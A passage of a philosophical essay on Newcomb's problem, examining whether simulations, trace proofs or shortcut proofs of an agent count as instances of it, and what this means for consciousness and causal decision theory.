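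One way to apply this account is to imagine changing the total in a simulator's memory from 3 to 4 after the first pass of the loop. The run then continues through (2, 4), (1, 6) and (0, 7). The final total is odd, so the simulator predicts "two boxes". The simulator therefore contains an instance of the agent.

A trace proof behaves the same way while someone is writing it, if the writer works out each line from the previous one. If the second line is changed to (2, 4), the writer continues with (1, 6) and (0, 7). The paper serves as memory and the writer as processor. The writer may be very slow and may not think of this as running anything, but the account doesn't require any particular speed or material.

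Checking a finished trace is different because the author has already written down every state, so the checker's work on one line doesn't produce the next. The checker reads (2, 3), works out that the next state should be (1, 5), and compares this with the next line. If someone has changed a line to (2, 4), the checker rejects the proof and never gets to (1, 6) or (0, 7). A million assistants could each check one line at the same time, and then every step would take place but nobody would follow the run. A checker can even skip most of the steps. Computer scientists proved in the early 1990s that any such proof can be written in a form where checking a few randomly chosen symbols exposes an error with high probability.

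A predictor that only checks a trace contains no instance of the agent, although whoever produced the trace probably contained one. Campero and colleagues mention a similar example from the philosopher Colin Klein, in which a videotape of a person's life goes through the same sequence of states as the life but computes nothing.

A shortcut proof contains no instance either. No part of the proof that counts odd numbers corresponds to the running total, so nothing in the proof could be altered to make the agent's run go differently. A proof that works through some parts of a program in full and replaces the rest with an argument contains instances of only the parts it works through.

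These verdicts assume some limit on how elaborate the pairing may be, and nobody has found one that everyone accepts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) examines whether causal requirements defeat Putnam's argument or merely invite stronger versions of it. One remedy it considers is an independent account of what a system's intermediate states represent. Krumm and Müller (2021) meet the same difficulty in mathematical form in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*. They count one machine as simulating another if a "simple" function can read the second machine's successive states off the first, but they have trouble saying which functions are simple. If any computable function could be used for decoding, a machine that only copied its input would count as able to run every program, because the decoding function could do all the computation. Someone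 who claimed to find the agent's running total in the proof about odd numbers would face much the same problem, since they would have to work out the total themselves.

### The same inputs and outputs

A third account requires only that the system give the right output for every input, whatever happens inside it. Campero and colleagues associate this approach with Alan Turing and illustrate the alternative, in which the method also matters, with two sorting methods, bubble sort and merge sort. Both turn any list into the same sorted list but by different steps, so they are the same computation under the third account and different ones under the alternative.

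The adding agent takes N as input, and its total is even exactly when N leaves a remainder of 0 or 3 on division by 4. Anyone who applies this rule to the last two digits of N gets the agent's output for every N, and so contains an instance of the agent on this account. A prover with unlimited time likewise contains an instance of every agent that halts on every input. A single proof about N = 10^12 isn't enough, because it covers only that value. A checker isn't enough either, because someone would have to supply it with a new trace for each N.

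Hemmo and Shenker object that anyone who relies on inputs and outputs to escape Putnam's argument ends up with behaviourism, the view that having a mind consists only in behaving a certain way. Putnam had noticed this himself. The objection has less force against a theory of prediction than against a theory of mind, because how the agent reaches its choice may not matter for prediction. It usually does matter to people who ask whether the agent is inside the predictor.

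| What the predictor does | Pairing of states | Matching causal structure | Same inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writes a trace proof line by line | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it can do so for every input |
| Only checks a trace proof | Yes | No, only separate steps | No |
| Finds a shortcut proof | Yes | No | Yes, if it can do so for every input |

On the causal account, a predictor that goes through all possible proofs in order of length contains no instance of the agent's run, however short the run is. The predictor lists strings of symbols and checks them, and the search doesn't derive one state from another. It stops at the shortest proof, which for N = 10^12 is far shorter than the trace, so it never writes the whole trace. It does write every string shorter than that proof, including the opening lines of the trace, but those lines appear because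 they come next in the list. Even when the trace is the shortest proof, as it might be for N = 3, the predictor produces it by listing strings and then checks it.

### Does perfect prediction require a simulation?

Neal argues that a predictor could predict people with, say, 99.99% accuracy only by simulating their thoughts. A person's choice might depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind, or on whether a pencil breaks during a calculation, and statistics about types of people can't capture that. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson reasons that a reliable predictor must contain a copy of the person because people can base the choice on anything they like, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters.

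For programs, the claim is false as a general rule. In a forum discussion of the problem, a programmer described a function that loops 999,000 times, changing a variable that never affects the result, and then returns 42. Anyone who reads the last line can predict the output. A defender of the claim replied that the function reduces to "return 42", and that whoever predicts its output is simulating this reduced version. This reply preserves the claim but weakens it. Every correct prediction of an output now counts as a simulation, but what is simulated may be a single line that leaves out everything the program did before returning.

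Aaronson's example has a similar weakness if the chooser is a program. Suppose the code looks up a stored name, finds "Miriam", counts six letters and one-boxes because six is even. A short proof can cite the stored name and the rule, and ignore the rest of the agent's memory. The predictor may have to search the whole program to find which part matters, but it doesn't have to run all of it. The argument works better against a predictor that has to commit to a method before it knows how the agent will decide.

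Krumm and Müller defend a more careful version of the claim. They imagine John, a cook who knows thousands of breakfasts and sometimes makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup in memory of his late Canadian wife. One evening, scientists scan his apartment and his brain, put the data and a powerful computer in a safe, and let the computer work out what he will cook. Whether it finishes before or after breakfast, they can later open the safe and show John that it got the answer without access to anything that happened that morning. Krumm and Müller argue that the finishing time makes no difference to whether John was free. The important question is whether something in the safe corresponded to his thoughts about his wife. If so, John in a sense made the decision in the safe as well.

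Krumm and Müller conjecture that every *universal* machine, meaning one that can reproduce the output of any program from its description, does so for most programs by some form of step-by-step simulation. Textbook universal machines work this way. But Krumm and Müller also describe a program that computes an enormous prime number and then stops without printing anything. One can modify a universal machine to recognise this program, and infinitely many trivial variants of it, and stop immediately without simulating them. They therefore limit the conjecture to a "sufficiently diverse" infinite set of programs, rather than all programs, and they haven't proved this weaker version.

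Their conjecture is most plausible for an agent whose choice has no proof much shorter than its run. A prover then has to do roughly as much work as the agent, but that work may have a different structure. Krumm and Müller suggest that a universal machine might scatter or encrypt its simulations so thoroughly that no simple function could recover the original states. Whether such a machine contains the agent depends on how much decoding one allows, which is the unsolved part of the causal account. It is reasonable to expect that predicting an agent with no such short proof requires an instance of it, but nobody has shown this.

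### Would a predicted mind have experiences?

The adding agent presumably feels nothing, no matter how it is run. But if a predictor has the source code of a program that reproduces a human mind, it matters whether predicting that mind creates someone with experiences.

Some theories imply that the predictor never contains an instance of the agent, at least on an ordinary computer. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another, and some of its supporters conclude that conventional computers aren't conscious whatever software they run. Hemmo and Shenker identify mental states with particular kinds of physical states, so a machine made of the wrong kind of material wouldn't share a person's mental states just by running the same program. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) reports Lerchner's (2026) more radical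 position that computation presupposes consciousness and so can't produce it. On any of these views, neither simulation nor proof does harm by creating an instance of the agent.

*Computational functionalism* is the view that the right computational organisation is enough for consciousness. If it is true, the accounts of implementation differ on which systems are conscious. Under the pairing account, the cup of tea would have experiences, and a single brain would have many minds because the same brain activity would carry out many computations. Most functionalists take this as a reason to reject the account.

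On the causal account, a simulated mind has experiences, but proving things about a mind doesn't produce any. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) takes this approach to simulations. It counts a system as conscious only if the system physically has the causal organisation that matters in the brain, so describing something as a brain simulation isn't enough. A shortcut proof may contain names for a person's thoughts, but those names don't have the causal organisation of the thoughts. A predictor could then prove that a person would refuse a painful bargain without creating anyone who has to consider it.

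The written trace is the awkward case for the causal account, which implies that a clerk with enough paper could create a mind by writing out its states over many centuries. Campero and colleagues cite related questions from their co-author Derek Shiller about a computer that pauses for 1,000 years in the middle of an experience. Does the experience last that long, or does the subject notice nothing? They suggest that a functionalist could add a requirement about physical timing without giving up the spirit of the view. The clerk's trace might fail that requirement while a fast simulation met it.

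The checked trace raises a different difficulty, because whether a system computes something depends partly on what it would have done in other circumstances, whereas experience seems to depend only on what actually happens. Klein points out that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking brain activity that would otherwise have occurred, not by disabling neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. If unused possibilities can't affect experience, a simulation and a machine that replays a recording of it, state by state, might seem to have the same experiences. A functionalist can reply that they also differ in what actually happens, since each state of the simulation produces the next, while the recording supplies every state of the replay. This reply seems sound, and it applies to a checked trace too.

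If having a mind's experiences depends only on inputs and outputs, a prover that could derive that mind's response to every possible situation would have its experiences without going through any of its thoughts. That is hard to believe, but it follows only for provers that could derive all of those responses.

### When causal decision theory needs an instance

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) has a reason to one-box if it might be the predictor's simulation, as Neal pointed out in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). Even a small chance of being the simulation can be enough reason to one-box.

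Suppose the agent cares only about how much money the original ends up with, and let q be the probability that it is the simulation. One-boxing loses $1,000 if the agent is the original and gains $1,000,000 for the original if the agent is the simulation. The average gain from one-boxing is therefore

1,000,000q − 1,000(1 − q) = 1,001,000q − 1,000 dollars.

This is positive when q is greater than 1/1001, so a CDT agent should one-box if it thinks there is more than about a 0.1% chance that it is the simulation. The predictor's accuracy doesn't appear in the formula. CDT considers the effect of one instance's choice and takes the other instance's choice as given.

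If the predictor always runs exactly one simulation, q is naturally one half, far above the threshold. It is less obvious what q should be if the predictor only sometimes runs one. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider a predictor that tosses a coin. On tails it simulates the agent and acts on the result, and on heads it fills the box at random. This makes it right 75% of the time. An agent that finds itself facing the boxes can reason in two ways:

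- "Halfers" keep the probability of tails at 1/2 and split it between the original and the simulation, so q = 1/4.
- "Thirders" count the expected number of agents in each position. There are three equally likely positions (the original after heads, the original after tails and the simulation after tails), so q = 1/3.

Both figures favour one-boxing. If the predictor runs a simulation with probability s instead of 1/2, halfers get q = s/2 and thirders get q = s/(1 + s). Halfers one-box when s is above 2/1001, about 0.2%, and thirders when s is above 1/1000. The thirders' threshold is better for this predictor because an agent that always one-boxes earns on average 1,000,000s − 1,000 dollars more per game than one that always two-boxes, which is positive exactly when s is above 1/1000.

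The threshold also applies only if the simulation's choice determines what goes in the box. A predictor that runs the agent and then ignores the result gives it no causal reason to one-box. Running the agent too many times can also remove that reason. Neal considers a predictor that runs three simulations and follows the majority, so that the agent has a 3/4 chance of being simulated. A simulation's choice affects the box only if the other two disagree, which never happens with a deterministic program because it gives the same output every time. If their choices are held fixed, the agent gains nothing from one-boxing if it is simulated and loses $1,000 if it is the original, an average loss of $250. CDT therefore favours two-boxing again. Neal finds that an agent able to randomise should one-box with a probability of about 99.98%, which earns it eight cents more on average than always one-boxing.

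Against a predictor that uses a shortcut proof, q is zero on the causal account and the formula gives a loss of $1,000. The CDT agent two-boxes, the predictor proves that it will, and the agent receives $1,000. Against a predictor that ran it once, the same agent would have one-boxed and received $1,000,000. Evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing against both predictors, and so does functional decision theory if a sound proof about the agent's output counts as depending on that output. Neither theory requires the agent to consider whether it might be inside the predictor.

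A CDT agent facing a trace proof has to settle the philosophical dispute before it can choose. It has a reason to one-box if it might be a trace that someone is writing, but probably not if the predictor is only checking a trace. A participant in the same forum discussion complained that CDT would need a module for finding copies of the agent in the world, and asked why a simulation should count as a copy when a prediction doesn't.

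Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps a prediction should count as an instance of the agent. If the agent believes that something will act exactly as it does, perhaps it should treat that thing as an exact copy of itself, whether or not it is a simulation. They show how to assign such beliefs so that CDT permits the policy with the best expected result, provided that the prediction varies continuously with the probability that the agent takes each option. A proof-based predictor may not meet this condition when the agent can randomise. An agent that one-boxes with 99.9% probability doesn't provably one-box, so the predictor leaves the box empty, as it would for an agent that always two-boxes, and fills it only when the probability reaches 100%.

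The suggestion that the agent might be the proof is also hard to accept as a literal claim about its location. An agent working through this argument knows that it is deliberating. A proof that skips the agent's deliberation contains no such process, so the agent can rule out being the proof. It could still choose as if it might be the proof, but then the reason for its choice is that the prediction depends on its output, and the uncertainty about its location is a way of describing that dependence in causal terms.

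### Can the agent know that it isn't the simulation?

An agent might reject the argument on the grounds that it is conscious and a simulation isn't. Neal accepts that this objection would succeed if detailed simulations were "zombies", which behave like people but have no experiences. In that case, a person would know that they weren't a zombie, and should treat the simulation like any statistical method and two-box. But Neal assumes functionalism, on which an accurate simulation of a conscious person is conscious too.

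The objection is weaker when the agent is a program. If the original reasons its way to "I am the original", an exact simulation reasons the same way and reaches the same conclusion, falsely. The agent therefore can't use this reasoning to tell which one it is. If some real difference did affect the agent's reasoning, such as a sign in the simulated room, the simulation might choose differently from the original, which would make the prediction unreliable. For example, a simulation that knew it was a simulation could one-box so that the predictor would fill the box, and the original could then two-box and take everything.

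A different objection is that a selfish simulation has no reason to help the original. The predictor will probably switch the simulation off as soon as it chooses, so the simulation gets nothing either way. The term 1,000,000q then disappears from the formula, leaving a loss of 1,000(1 − q) dollars from one-boxing. CDT therefore recommends two-boxing for every q below 1.

Neal finds such selfishness bizarre, because the simulation has nearly the same thoughts as the original and never knows that it isn't the original. He also doubts that such selfishness is coherent, because people change from minute to minute, and someone who cared nothing for a person almost identical to themselves would seem to have no reason to care about their own future. In the 2006 paper he also pointed out that the problem disappears if the chooser had always meant to give the money to charity. These replies show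 that many agents have reason to care about the original's payoff, but not that every rational agent must. A program is a simpler case, because the programmer can make its goal the amount of money paid out in the real world.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks uncertainty about who one is can't rescue CDT. He accepts that it can lead an unselfish agent to one-box against a simulator, but he considers selfishness perfectly consistent and notes that decision theorists don't normally object to what an agent wants. His main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two exact copies of a deterministic program in identical rooms. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself, and each cares only about its own money. They will make the same choice, so both will get $1,000,000 or both will get $1,000. Under CDT, both should take the $1,000 even if neither knows which copy it is, because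 taking it is better for either copy if the other's choice is fixed. Carlsmith considers this result absurd.

Defenders of CDT can accept the result. Neal discusses a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, played by two embezzlers who aren't copies of each other, and concludes that both should take the $1,000. But the example still shows that the argument from self-location depends on one instance's choice benefiting the other and on both wanting the same thing, as they do in Newcomb's problem.

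Carlsmith also doubts that a predictor has to use a simulation in the cases where one-boxing seems right. He imagines playing many practice rounds with toy money, and finding the box full every time he one-boxes and empty every time he two-boxes. That pattern persuades him to one-box, and the thought that he might be a simulation plays no part. Shortcut proofs strengthen this objection because they produce the same pattern without a simulation. They also remove the complication of selfishness. An agent that cares only about the real payoff would one-box for the original's sake if it might be a simulation, but under CDT it still two-boxes against the prover and leaves with $1,000.
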